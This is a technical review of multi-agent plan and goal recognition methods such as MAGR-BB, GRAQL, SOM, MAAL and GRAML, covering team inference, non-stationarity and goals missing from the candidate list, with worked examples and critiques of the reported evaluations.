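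DARE turns the problem into logical constraints. A solution must include every observed action, and each action must be possible at the time it occurs. Among valid solutions, DARE ranks those with shorter plans and smaller teams higher. In one example, a hoist lifts block C off block B, and later another hoist puts B on A. The step of picking up B is missing from the record, so DARE adds it. DARE also puts the two hoists in the same team, because B could not have been picked up while C was on top of it.

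Under one general rule, two agents belong to the same team if one creates or removes a condition that the other needs. The rule works when only teammates affect each other. But if one cook takes the last egg just before another can use it, the rule counts them as teammates even if they are rivals.

Zhuo and colleagues tested DARE with 20 to 100 agents. With 60 agents and complete records, it found the right teams and goal every time. Its accuracy fell as more steps were missing from the records, and a method with a plan library did better when many were missing, but that library contained every plan that occurred in the test. The test also favoured DARE, because the researchers defined the correct teams as those that scored highest on DARE's own criterion, which favours short plans and small teams. The results therefore don't show how well real teams fit this criterion.

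Zhuo (2019), in *Recognizing Multi-Agent Plans When Action Models and Team Plans Are Both Incomplete*, combined the two kinds of knowledge. According to Rieffer-Champlin (2023), in *Team Plan Recognition*, this method takes a library of team plans as well as action models, an initial state and goals, and tolerates gaps in all of them. It can handle more situations than the 2010 method but is more likely to infer something false.

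### Planning for every possible team

*Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* (Argenta and Doyle, 2016) extends Ramírez and Geffner's approach to cover teams. The observer needs a domain model, the complete initial state, a list of the agents and a list of candidate goals. The observer then applies the 2009 equal-cost test to each possible team and goal, using only that team's actions.

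Ten agents can be partitioned into teams in 115,975 ways, too many to plan for one by one. Argenta and Doyle therefore assume that teams do not affect each other. A team's costs are then the same in every partition that contains it, so the observer needs to consider each possible team only once. A group of n agents has 2ⁿ − 1 possible teams, which is 1,023 for ten agents.

A faster version starts by assuming that all the agents work together on every goal, then removes an agent from a goal's team if that agent's actions raise the cost. This works only if extra members never make a team less efficient. It could fail in a kitchen so narrow that two cooks get in each other's way.

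Both versions also assume that every agent acts optimally. In *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (P-Maprap)*, Argenta and Doyle (2017) relaxed this assumption by ranking hypotheses according to how much the observed actions raise the cost. They tested the method on 107 block-stacking problems with one or two teams, up to five agents and 20 candidate goals. The true hypothesis always ranked first or tied for first, but in most problems with several agents, it was still tied with others when the record ended.

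Of the seven methods that Rieffer-Champlin reviewed, only this one was designed to work while the team is still acting, whereas the others analyse a finished record. Rieffer-Champlin also notes that two other methods based on planners ran out of time more often as problems became more complex, for example when more agents were involved.

### Several goals but no teams

Dann and colleagues address a related problem in which the observer is also an agent with its own goals. The observer stores its intentions as trees of plans and subgoals, and it has to predict another agent's actions to decide what to do next. The tests include only one other agent, which may have several goals, and the method does not identify teams.

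Dann and colleagues learn one Q-function for each candidate goal rather than one for every combination of goals, so ten goals require ten Q-functions instead of 1,024. The observer then accepts every goal whose distance from the observations is within a fixed margin of the smallest distance.

In one run of the researchers' crafting game, the other agent wanted to make an axe, a bed and a bridge. When it collected iron, which axes and bridges require but beds do not, the observer wrongly became confident that it did not want a bed. This mistake does little harm if the observer still predicts the next few actions correctly. Across the tests, an agent with this recogniser scored on average 0.79 points more than one that ignored the other agent, and 0.20 points less than one that knew the other agent's goals.

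### One policy for every team and goal

Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi's MAGR-BB (Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Branch-and-Bound) infers both teams and goals. Its observer sees the full state and the joint action, which is the combination of all agents' actions at the same step. The method assumes that the teams do not change.

Extending GRAQL to teams would require a separate Q-function for every combination of team and goal. Thomas and colleagues instead train a single neural network by reinforcement learning. To predict an agent's action, the network receives five inputs:

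- the current state
- which agent is acting
- which agents are in its team
- the team's goal
- what its teammates have already done in the same step, with the agents taken in a fixed order

During training, the network receives the real team and goal. During recognition, the observer enters a hypothetical team and goal but leaves the recorded states and actions unchanged. Suppose agent 1 clears block B while agent 2 is holding block A. To test whether they are working together to put A on B, the observer enters that team and goal along with agent 1's action, and the network outputs the probability of agent 2's action. To test whether agents 2 and 3 are the team instead, the observer changes the team and leaves out agent 1's action.

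The score of a team T with goal g after t steps is

S_t(T, g) = Σ log max(π(a | s, i, T, g, c), ε),

where the sum is over the t steps and over the agents i in the team. Here a is the agent's recorded action, s is the state, and c is what its teammates have already done in that step. The constant ε is 10⁻¹⁰, so an action that is impossible under the hypothesis adds about −23 to the score instead of minus infinity. If the episode ends and the team has not achieved g, the score falls by another 2 points. Apart from these adjustments, the score is the swapped KL-divergence with the sign reversed, so the highest score marks the best fit.

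The score of a complete hypothesis is the sum of its teams' scores:

S_t(P, g₁, …, g_K) = Σ S_t(T_k, g_k), over the K teams in partition P.

This sum is valid because a team's score does not depend on the goals of the other teams. The observer can therefore calculate the score for each pairing of a team with a goal once and use it in every hypothesis that contains that pairing.

### Discarding partitions that cannot win

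The highest score that any hypothesis with partition P can reach is

U_t(P) = Σ max S_t(T_k, g), with the maximum over the candidate goals g of each team.

Suppose four agents form two pairs, each pair has two candidate goals, X and Y, and the observer wants only the best hypothesis. The scores might be:

| Partition | First pair, X | First pair, Y | Second pair, X | Second pair, Y | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
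| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | −2 | −7 | −3 | −8 | −5 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | −6 | −9 | −4 | −5 | −10 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | −9 | −11 | −7 | −12 | −16 |

The best hypothesis with the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} scores −5. The other two partitions can score at most −10 and −16, whatever their goals, so the observer can discard them. The observer has to construct only one of the 12 complete hypotheses.

The old bounds still hold at the next step, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and so further observations can lower a score but never raise it. If the leading hypothesis falls from −5 to −6, it still scores higher than any other partition could, so the observer does not need to run the network for the others. It would have to update the partition {1, 3} and {2, 4} only if the leading score fell below −10.

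MAGR-BB keeps the ten best hypotheses instead of one, so it compares each partition's bound with the tenth-best score. It never discards a partition containing a hypothesis that could have scored higher than the tenth. The final list is therefore the same as if the observer had checked every hypothesis, except that ties for tenth place may be resolved differently. This guarantee covers only the search, so the listed hypotheses can still be wrong if the network's probabilities are poor.

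### A test with four agents

Thomas and colleagues tested MAGR-BB with four agents in two teams of two. Each team had its own workspace with seven blocks and had to stack two, three or four of them in a particular order. That gives 7 × 6 + 7 × 6 × 5 + 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 1,092 candidate goals per team. Four agents can form two pairs in three ways, and either pair can have either workspace, so there are six partitions. Combining each partition with a goal for each team gives 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 hypotheses at each step.

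The researchers used five trajectories at each of four noise levels. The noise level is the probability that all agents choose random valid actions at a given step. The observer's final answer was right in all 20 runs. The table shows the average number of steps before its leading hypothesis was first correct.

| Noise | Teams correct | Teams and goals correct | Length of episode |
|---|---|---|---|
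| 0% | 1.6 steps | 6.4 steps | 7.0 steps |
| 5% | 1.6 steps | 6.4 steps | 7.0 steps |
| 10% | 1.6 steps | 6.8 steps | 7.4 steps |
| 20% | 1.6 steps | 7.2 steps | 8.4 steps |

The observer identified the teams early but their goals only about one step before the end, probably because many stacks begin the same way. A team that has put A on B may have finished, or may be about to add C. A robot meant to help would have had little time to do so.

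The separate workspaces probably made the teams much easier to find. If a hypothesis puts an agent in the wrong workspace, the agent's first move with a block is impossible under that hypothesis, and the hypothesis is penalised about 23 points. The observer could therefore identify the teams by noting which blocks each agent touched, without detecting any coordination. A simple rule that groups agents by workspace might have done as well, but Thomas and colleagues compared MAGR-BB only with other versions of itself.

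The perfect score is also weak evidence, because five right answers out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 percent. Combining the noise levels may not add much evidence, since the results at 0 and 5 percent are identical and the runs may share trajectories.

Thomas and colleagues write that the observer has no access to the agents' true policies, but they do not say which policy produced the observed trajectories. It was probably the same network that did the scoring. They call the trajectories "rollouts", the usual term for running a trained policy. They also argue that the true hypothesis stands out because the network completes 98 percent of its own tasks, which would follow only if the observed agents behave like the network. If the same network did produce the trajectories, the observer had an almost perfect model of the agents, and the test does not show how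 well MAGR-BB would recognise teams of people or of differently trained agents.

### How much work the search saves

At the final step, MAGR-BB constructed 10 complete hypotheses instead of 7.15 million. It was still only 2.43 to 2.91 times as fast as the exhaustive version, because that version also stores the score for each team and goal and adds the scores up. With six partitions, two teams in each and 1,092 goals per team, the exhaustive version calculates only 13,104 scores per step. Branch and bound reduced these calculations by about half at the three lower noise levels and by 39 percent at the highest.

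Most of the saving therefore comes from adding up separate team scores, which matters more when the observer knows less. In the test, the observer knew that there were two teams of two. If the four agents could form any teams, and every team could have any of the 1,092 goals, there would be about 1.4 trillion hypotheses. But there are only 15 possible teams, so the observer would need 16,380 scores per step. With many more agents, the number of partitions would still be a problem, because MAGR-BB goes through the partitions one by one, even if it discards most immediately.

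Because the observer adds up separate scores, it cannot use one team's goal to explain another team's behaviour. Thomas and colleagues point out that the method does not strictly require separate workspaces, but they leave shared resources to future work. If both teams used the same blocks, one team might take a longer route to its goal to leave block C for the other. The network's input would include the state and the first team's hypothetical goal, but not the other team's need for C, so the detour might count as evidence against the first team's true goal.

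## Why do Q-functions learned for one agent mislead when other agents are present?

Other agents cause a more basic problem for GRAQL than for MAGR-BB, because GRAQL learns Q-functions for a single actor. Any other agents present during training become part of the environment, so the learned Q-values depend on how those agents behave.

Suppose two robots each choose between a left room and a right room every morning, without knowing the other's choice. An observer wants to know whether one of them, the actor, is trying to meet its partner or avoid it. The actor gets a reward of 100 if it succeeds. During training, the partner went left on 90 percent of mornings. Going right was therefore worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 for "meet" and 0.9 × 100 = 90 for "avoid".

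Later, the partner starts going right on 90 percent of mornings. An actor that wants to meet it notices the change and goes right too. The stored values are still 10 and 90, so the observer concludes that the actor wants to avoid its partner. If the policy is the plain ratio and the priors are equal, the probability of "avoid" is 0.9 after one morning and 0.999 after three, so more observations make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

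The general argument has four steps:

1. In a shared environment, the next state and the reward depend on the joint action. If the actor does a and the others do b, the value to the actor is Q(s, a, b).
2. The actor controls only a, so the value of its own action is an average over what the others might do. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write this average as Q(s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · Q(s, a, b), where π is the others' joint policy.
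3. If π changes, Q(s, a) can change too, even though the actor's goal and the environment are the same.
4. An actor that adapts to the change will pursue the same goal by different actions, which the observer then compares with outdated values.

| Partner goes right | Value of going right, "meet" | Value of going right, "avoid" | Best choice for "meet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of mornings | 10 | 90 | Left |
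| 50% of mornings | 50 | 50 | Either |
| 90% of mornings | 90 | 10 | Right |

This argument follows from the definitions, except for the assumption that the actor adapts to its partner's new habit. If the actor has not noticed the habit, it will still go left to meet the partner, and the old Q-functions will identify its goal correctly where updated ones would not. The observer therefore needs to know what the actor expects its partner to do, which may differ from what the partner does.

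Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return may change even when its own policy and the environment stay the same. The open dishwasher door also made stored Q-functions wrong, but a camera can detect an open door, whereas it can record only the actions that result from a policy.

The problem gets worse if several agents are learning at once. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how agents can enter an endless cycle of adapting to one another. If the actor wants to meet its partner but the partner wants to avoid it, the actor learns to go right, the partner learns to go left, the actor follows, and so on. Their goals stay the same while their preferred rooms keep changing. Old training data can also mislead, because they reflect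 the other agents' old policies. According to *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022), the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer apply.

Amado and colleagues tested GRAQL only with single actors, so their results don't show how often other agents would cause such errors.

### Several equilibria for the same goals

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Agents that learn together may settle into one, but there can be several. If two robots want to meet, both going left every morning is one equilibrium, and both going right is another. Two pairs of robots with identical goals may therefore behave differently, and Q-functions learned with one pair can be wrong for the other.

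Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. If one robot wants to meet the other, and the other wants to avoid it, the only equilibrium is for each to choose between the two rooms at random with equal probability. Each of the four combinations of rooms then occurs on a quarter of the mornings. The record would look the same if the robots swapped goals, so no amount of observation can reveal which robot wants to meet the other.

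This ambiguity also affects multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward functions of several agents from their joint behaviour. Its methods usually assume the agents have reached some kind of equilibrium. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) works out exactly which rewards are consistent with an observed equilibrium in which no agent chooses at random. Its example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone.

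Suppose both hunters hunt the stag. For hunter 1, this shows only that the stag is at least as good a choice as the hare while hunter 2 hunts the stag. Hunter 1's rewards when hunter 2 hunts a hare could be anything. The observation is therefore consistent with a game in which hunter 1 prefers the stag whatever hunter 2 does, and with one in which the hunters could settle on different animals. An observer who assumes the wrong rewards could explain everything so far and still make a bad prediction as soon as hunter 2 changes its behaviour.

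Freihaut and Ramponi address this by assuming that agents choose somewhat at random but favour better actions, as in a softmax policy. Every action then has some probability, which shows how its value compares with the others. Both they and Villin and Dimitrakakis describe the equilibrium of such a game as unique, but it is unique only if the choices are random enough. If both robots want to meet and β is 0.01, the only equilibrium is for each to pick either room with equal probability. If β is 0.1, the choices are less random and there are two more equilibria, one in which both robots almost always go left and one in which both almost always go right. An observer can still work backwards from an equilibrium it has seen, but it can't always predict from the rewards which one the agents will reach.

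### Shared rewards and helpful agents

When agents share a reward, one agent's behaviour may reveal another's goal instead of its own. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes a game with five doors. Two agents each have a private goal behind one of the doors, and a door stays open only while somebody stands on its switch across the room. Both agents receive the same reward when either reaches its goal, so one has to hold a door open for the other.

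Suppose an agent whose own goal is behind door 2 stands on switch 4. This suggests that its partner wants to go through door 4. An observer whose Q-functions cover only "reach goal 1", "reach goal 2" and so on cannot explain this well. Once the agent is helping, its own goal no longer affects its actions, so even a better distance formula could not recover that goal from them.

Villin and Dimitrakakis study a related ambiguity. In their model, agent i's total reward in a group of n agents is

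Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ / (n − 1) · Σ rₖ,

where rᵢ is the agent's own interest, the sum covers the other agents' interests, and λᵢ measures altruism. It is positive for a helpful agent, 0 for a selfish one and negative for one that wants to harm others. Suppose a cook opens the window whenever a certain colleague is in the kitchen. The cook may like fresh air or may be doing it for the colleague. Watching the same two people for longer might not settle the question, but watching the cook with a colleague who hates draughts could.

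Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can separate the two motives by watching agents in different groups. A new colleague behaves differently, which changes the cook's effective transition function and rules out some possible rewards. If every agent appears in two groups and the groups' behaviour differs enough, the observer can recover each agent's own rewards up to a constant. In the best case, one extra agent and three groups are enough.

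The proof assumes that the agents have reached an equilibrium with softmax policies. The main inference method drops this assumption by estimating the policies first and the rewards afterwards. But the model still assumes that agents know each other's interests and are equally altruistic towards everyone, so it excludes a cook who is considerate only to friends.

In experiments with random games and a cooking game with antisocial chefs, using several groups made it possible to recover both the agents' interests and their altruism accurately. Using rewards that mixed the two motives to create altruistic agents could instead produce an agent that worked against the others.

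### Joint actions, local views and private signals

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions in every state, four have 625 and ten have almost 10 million. A table of joint Q-values quickly becomes too large to fill. Freihaut and Ramponi prove an upper bound on the number of samples one method of inferring rewards needs, and this bound is proportional to the number of joint actions. Each additional agent with five actions therefore multiplies the bound by five. Another method might need far fewer samples. For example, Thomas and colleagues' network predicts one agent's action at a time and needs no table of combinations.

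When agents have only local observations, it is less certain what they know about each other. An actor that can't see its partner's recent choices may assume the partner still follows its old habit, and the partner may rely on that assumption. The observer may therefore have to consider what each agent believes about the other's beliefs. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, include such beliefs in their formal model but note that these models are hard to solve even with specialised methods. They simplify the problem by estimating only what the others believe about an agent's goal.

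Agents may also exchange signals that the observer does not understand. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys networks in which agents can send just the essential meaning of a message because they share a knowledge base from which to reconstruct the rest. An observer without that knowledge base may not understand any of the messages, even if it sees them all.

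Suppose the partner flashes a light once or twice each morning before it chooses a room. The actor always goes left after one flash and right after two. The actor wants to meet its partner if one flash means "I am going left", but wants to avoid it if one flash means "I am going right". An observer who sees only the flashes and the actor can't tell which is true. Watching where the partner goes would solve the problem here, but signals about future plans or private information are harder to check. The case for this difficulty is theoretical, and none of the recognition tests described so far included signals in an unknown code.

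### Updating the values for a new partner

The simplest remedy is to store the joint values Q(s, a, b) and average them over the partner's current policy. In the two-room example, each goal needs only four numbers. For "meet", the value is 100 if both robots choose the same room and 0 otherwise. If the partner has gone right on 18 of the last 20 mornings, the observer calculates that going right is worth 90 for "meet" and 10 for "avoid", without new training. This only partly solves the problem in longer tasks, because Q(s, a, b) also depends on what the other agents do in later steps.

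Another option is to learn separate Q-functions for different kinds of partner. Wang and Wu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, used a similar idea to help agents act. For each agent, they trained one policy for each of a limited number of scenarios, and a predictor that chose among the policies using local information. Their agents adapted better to changing environments than those trained with the comparison methods.

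An observer could do the same for recognition. Suppose there are two equally common types of partner, one that goes left 90 percent of the time and one that goes right 90 percent of the time, and the actor knows which type it has. If both robots go right on the first morning, the likelihood is proportional to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for "meet" and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "avoid". "Meet" therefore has a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.1 under the old Q-functions. This requires more training, since ten goals and five types of partner would need 50 Q-functions. A partner of an unfamiliar type could still mislead the observer.

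### Using one's own policy as a model

Opponent modelling means learning to predict other agents, including cooperative ones. Raileanu and colleagues' method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), is close to goal recognition because it infers an explicit goal for the other agent. Each agent has a neural network that takes the state, the agent's own goal and its current guess about the other's goal, and outputs a probability for each action.

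To improve its guess of the other agent's goal, an agent using SOM runs its own network from the other's position, with the guess as the goal. It then adjusts the guess, usually ten times per step, to make the other's last action more probable. The agent is looking for the goal that would have led it to act as the other did. Because it uses its own policy for this, its model of the other changes as it learns.

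Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM in three two-player games with three to five possible goals. It inferred the other player's goal correctly in about 60 to 80 percent of episodes, counting only guesses that stayed correct until the end. In a competitive game about collecting ingredients, it won about 75 to 80 percent of the time against agents that did not infer goals. Its advantage over such agents was smaller in the door game, probably in part because it took longer to infer the goal.

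The third game shows that an agent can predict another player's actions without recognising its goal. Each player has a secret colour, and both players gain by collecting coins of either player's colour but lose by collecting coins of the remaining colour. Two comparison methods correctly predicted the other player's next action about half the time, yet their agents collected as many coins of the harmful colour as of the partner's. SOM's agents collected significantly more of the partner's colour.

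But SOM assumes that the other agent is similar to the agent modelling it. If one robot has learned to meet partners on the left and another has learned to meet them on the right, each would misread the other. The tests also gave both players a full view of the environment and a known list of goals that did not change during the game. Raileanu and colleagues leave unfamiliar partners and changing strategies to future work.

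### Opponent modelling with a limited view

More recent methods infer something about the other agents from the learner's own limited observations. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that SOM needs a list of goals, which is unavailable in many environments. Their method, MIX, trains four networks to predict the opponents' actions, the opponents' observations, future states and the learner's own future rewards. It then combines the networks' internal representations, using weights learned for each task. The networks need the opponents' data only during training.

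MIX matched or beat three other opponent-modelling methods in most tests, which included simplified poker, a chase with a limited view, food collection and football. The most useful kind of prediction depended on the game. In poker, predicting the opponent's observations and future states helped most, because the opponent holds a hidden card. A rival method that predicts future states did well at collecting food with a full view, but in one version of the limited-view chase it did worse than an agent with no opponent model.

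Performance generally fell when the learner met opponents that were not in its training set. The researchers also assume that each opponent's policy is fixed, so the method can handle a new partner but has not been tested on one that keeps learning. MIX outputs a list of numbers that helps the learner act, rather than naming a goal. A simple classifier could identify the learner's opponent from these numbers with better-than-chance accuracy, so an observer might use them to choose the right set of Q-functions.

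Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, infer an opponent's goal in a game where two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. The agents can see only two or five cells in each direction, and not through walls. A neural network uses the learner's recent observations to produce a heat map, Ĝ, of where the opponent is probably heading. The learner's Q-function takes this map as an extra input, so it becomes Q(o, a, Ĝ), where o is what the learner sees.

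The heat map is trained on finished games. If the opponent reached a piece of food at step 20, that location is used as the correct answer for the steps leading up to it. This training uses information about the opponent that the learner does not have while playing.

The table shows how many more pieces of food the learner collected per game than a similar learner without a heat map. Each game had seven pieces of food, so an equal share was 3.5. For the last column, the researchers replaced the heat map with zeros after training.

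| Opponent | View | With heat map | Heat map removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to nearest food (used in training) | 2 cells | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Goes to random food | 2 cells | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Tracks the learner | 2 cells | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Goes to nearest food (used in training) | 5 cells | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Goes to random food | 5 cells | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracks the learner | 5 cells | +0.02 | −0.10 |

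These results come from a training method that worked well for both learners. The heat map helped against opponents looking for food but hardly at all against one that tracked the learner. Petran and Edelkamp argue that a tracker's goal is the learner itself, and the learner already knows its own position. The heat map also added little when food was densely placed, because losing one piece to the opponent matters less there.

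With a simpler training method, the learner without a heat map often failed to learn properly. On the dense map with the narrow view, it collected 47 to 68 percent of an equal share, while the learner with a heat map never fell below 80 percent. Removing the heat map after training made almost no difference there, so it helped mainly by making training more stable.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Each setting had only three training runs, and with a two-cell view, the advantage against the opponent that goes to random food was no larger than the variation between runs. The heat map summarises up to 50 past observations that the other learner did not receive, so some of the benefit may come from memory rather than goal recognition. Removing the map gives the network an input that never occurred in training, which may exaggerate the loss. All the opponents followed fixed rules, so the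 tests do not cover opponents that learn.

### Training agents to make their goals clear

A cooperative actor can learn to behave in a way that is easier to interpret. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) defines the legibility of an action as the probability a person assigns to the actor's true goal after seeing part of its path. An earlier method calculates legibility from the best Q-function for each goal. Liu and colleagues point out that this is difficult when several agents are learning, because their policies keep changing.

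In Liu and colleagues' own method, MAAL, each agent estimates what the others believe about its goal and receives a bonus for actions that bring this belief closer to the truth. In one example, two agents should use the same exit of a maze, but only the leader knows which one, so the follower has to work it out. The leader's shortest route to exit B looks like a route to exit C for the first five steps, and the agents need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can take a shortcut and the total falls to 16.

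The bonus is the reduction in the KL-divergence between the follower's belief and the true goal, multiplied by a weight β. As printed, the divergence is infinite whenever the follower gives any probability to a wrong exit. Swapping the two distributions solves this, and the bonus becomes

β · log [b_t(g) / b_{t−1}(g)],

where b_t(g) is the follower's probability for the true goal after step t. An action that raises this probability from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.69β.

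In a maze with four exits, the follower identified the right one in less than 70 percent of episodes without the bonus and in nearly all of them with a large enough β. The bonus also cut the time it needed from nearly half of the episode to about a quarter. MAAL had the highest score of all the methods tested with β = 0.01, but its score fell sharply with β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents then put too much effort into showing their goal and not enough into reaching it.

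MAAL scored 0.89 when combined with Q-learning, compared with 0.54 for independent Q-learning and 0.49 or less for four methods designed for several agents. This comparison does not isolate the effect of legibility, because MAAL's follower also had a separate goal recogniser. The scores also don't fit the stated rewards of 1 for success and −0.1 per move, under which a score of 0.89 would allow only about one move. Adding the legibility bonus to an agent that already has the recogniser is a fairer test, and with one learning algorithm it raised the success rate from 15 to 20 percent.

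Legible training is useful only if somebody can influence how the actor learns. It does not help with an indifferent or deceptive actor. An agent that is clear to one follower may also confuse another whose expectations differ.

### When single-agent recognition still works

GRAQL's Q-functions remain valid if the other agents behave as they did in training, because their actions are then part of the transition function, like a slippery floor. The observer can check whether they still do by watching them. If the partner still went left 90 percent of the time, the chance of seeing it go right on at least nine of ten mornings would be less than one in 100 million, so an observer who sees this should stop relying on the old Q-values.

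The other agents' policies also don't matter if the actor's best action for each goal is the same whatever those agents do, and the observer compares the goals by these best actions. For example, a robot with an almost empty battery should go to its charger wherever its partner is.

Weak interaction is usually harmless too. In the five-cell corridor, a step right from cell 3 is worth 90 if the goal is the right end and 72.9 if it is the left. If other agents can change each Q-value in that cell by at most 8.5, an actor heading for the right end will still prefer to step right, and an observer who sees that step will still rank the right end first. Two cooks at opposite ends of a large kitchen may affect each other this little for most of the evening, but they will affect each other more when both need the oven.

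## What can be inferred when nobody has listed the possible goals?

Nearly all the recognisers described so far rely on a list of candidate goals that includes the true one. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* points out that this assumption is part of the standard definition of the problem, and even the language models in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* rank the goals on such a list.

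### A confident answer from an incomplete list

Suppose a robot's list of possible goals contains breakfast, dinner and a packed lunch, but the cook is baking a birthday cake. The robot sees six actions, each of which has probability 0.1 if the cook is making breakfast and 0.05 if the cook is making either of the other meals. The likelihood of all six is therefore one in a million for breakfast and one in 64 million for each of the others. With equal priors, the robot gives breakfast a probability of 64 / (64 + 1 + 1), or about 0.97.

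Breakfast still explains the actions very poorly. If each action in a typical breakfast has a probability of 0.5, six such actions are about 16,000 times as likely as the ones the robot saw. But Bayes' rule divides each goal's share by the total for the listed goals, so the final probabilities show only that breakfast fits better than the alternatives. Six more actions of the same kind would raise the probability of breakfast to 0.9995, even though it explains them just as poorly.

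In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) tested two methods with the true goal missing from the list. The older method, OWR, confidently chose a wrong destination, while their own, also called WoRD, became uncertain. OWR tracks the actor with a separate filter for each destination and a hand-written model of how the actor moves. WoRD uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise step by step into a plausible path to a given destination. It generates paths to each listed destination and steers them towards the observed positions. A destination loses probability if even the steered paths fit those positions badly.

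That is a better way to fail, but WoRD's probabilities still add up to 1 over the listed destinations, so an even split could mean either that the true goal is missing or that it is too early to tell two listed goals apart.

False confidence is common even when the list of possible goals is complete. In tests on recordings of real pedestrians at intersections, OWR gave a wrong destination a probability of at least 0.92 at 48 percent of the moments tested, compared with 17 percent for WoRD. The exact rates are doubtful because OWR's is inconsistent with the Brier score that Anschel and Keren also report. This score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities at each moment, then averages the sums over all moments. Each confident mistake adds at least 1.69 to the sum for its moment, so OWR's average should be at least 0.81, but the published figure is 0.48.

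### Adding "none of these"

An observer can add "none of these" to the list, but must then decide how likely the observed actions would be if that were true. A simple choice is to assume that a cook with an unlisted goal is equally likely to take any available action. If five actions are available at each step, the likelihood of the six observed actions is 0.2⁶, or 64 in a million. With a prior of 0.1 for "none of these" and 0.3 for each meal, "none of these" gets a probability of 0.95. With ten available actions, the likelihood falls to one in a million and the probability to 0.24. The result depends heavily on how finely the observer divides behaviour into actions.

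The observer can also give no answer when even the best goal fits poorly. Breakfast gave the observed actions an average probability of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 per action would reject it. But a clumsy cook who really is making breakfast might also fall below 0.2. To set the threshold well, the observer needs examples of clumsy cooks and of cooks with unlisted goals, and the second kind is hard to collect in advance.

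Masters and Sardina's rationality measure, which falls when the actor's path is inefficient for every listed goal, could also serve as a warning that the real goal is not on the list. Suppose two listed goals are each 10 steps away and the actor walks 6 steps directly away from both. The shortest route to either goal that includes this walk takes 22 steps, so the measure is 10/22, or about 0.45. But it would have the same value if the actor wanted one of the listed goals and was lost.

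None of these checks helps while an agent with an unlisted goal behaves as it would with a listed one. For example, a cook making toast to grind into breadcrumbs behaves just like one making toast for breakfast until they take out the grinder.

### Goals that arrive after training

Sometimes the list of possible goals changes and somebody tells the observer. *GRAML* gives the example of someone adding a recipe to the book from which a robot recognises dishes. GRAQL would have to learn a Q-function for the new dish, and its actor-critic successor, DRACO, would have to train a policy for it.

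*ODGR* (2024) formalised this problem as online dynamic goal recognition, which has three phases. The observer first learns about the environment, then receives a set of goals and adapts to it, and finally receives observation sequences to explain. A new set of goals can arrive at any time and restart the second phase. The paper's method learns Q-functions for some base goals in the first phase and reuses them for new goals in the second. The reused values are estimates, so the method should work best when a new goal resembles some of the base goals.

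The method in *GRAML*, short for "goal recognition as metric learning", does not need a Q-function or policy for each new goal. It learns to judge whether two observation sequences lead to the same goal:

1. Train agents to reach a set of base goals and record their behaviour.
2. Pair up the recordings, with random parts missing, and label each pair 1 if both lead to the same goal and 0 if they don't.
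3. Train a neural network to turn each recording into a list of numbers, v, so that recordings with the same goal get similar lists.
4. When a new goal arrives, obtain at least one example of an agent reaching it.
5. Compare the actor's behaviour with the examples for each current goal, and choose the goal with the highest average similarity.

The similarity of two recordings is

exp(−Σ |v₁[i] − v₂[i]|),

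which is 1 if the lists are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the differences add up to 0.5, the similarity is 0.61, and if they add up to 2, it is 0.14.

One version of GRAML trains a separate agent for each of five base goals, and then needs an example from an expert or a planner for each new goal. The other trains a single goal-conditioned policy, which can produce the examples itself. The table shows accuracy with one example per goal. Each problem had three to nine goals, five on average, so random guessing would be right about a fifth of the time. The first number in each cell is for GRAML and the second is for the comparison method.

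| Environment | Comparison method | First 30% of steps | First 70% | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grids | GRAQL | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.58 | 0.82, 0.90 |
| Two point mazes | DRACO | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.80, 0.84 |
| Parking | Goal-conditioned DRACO | 0.43, 0.42 | 0.76, 0.54 | 0.89, 0.71 |
| Robot arm | Goal-conditioned DRACO | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.82, 0.79 | 0.92, 0.95 |

Most standard deviations were around 0.2, so only the larger gaps in the parking environment are clear. GRAML's main advantage is speed. It adapted to a new set of goals in 36 seconds for parking and 87 seconds for the robot arm when its own policy produced the examples. A planner needed about 75 seconds per goal in the grids. GRAQL and DRACO failed to adapt within two hours in the grids and mazes, and DRACO needed ten hours for five parking goals.

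Two of the timing results deserve caution. The researchers count GRAML's adaptation time as zero when an expert supplies the examples, which leaves out the expert's work. They also report that goal-conditioned DRACO ran out of time while adapting, although they describe it as learning its policy before the goals arrive.

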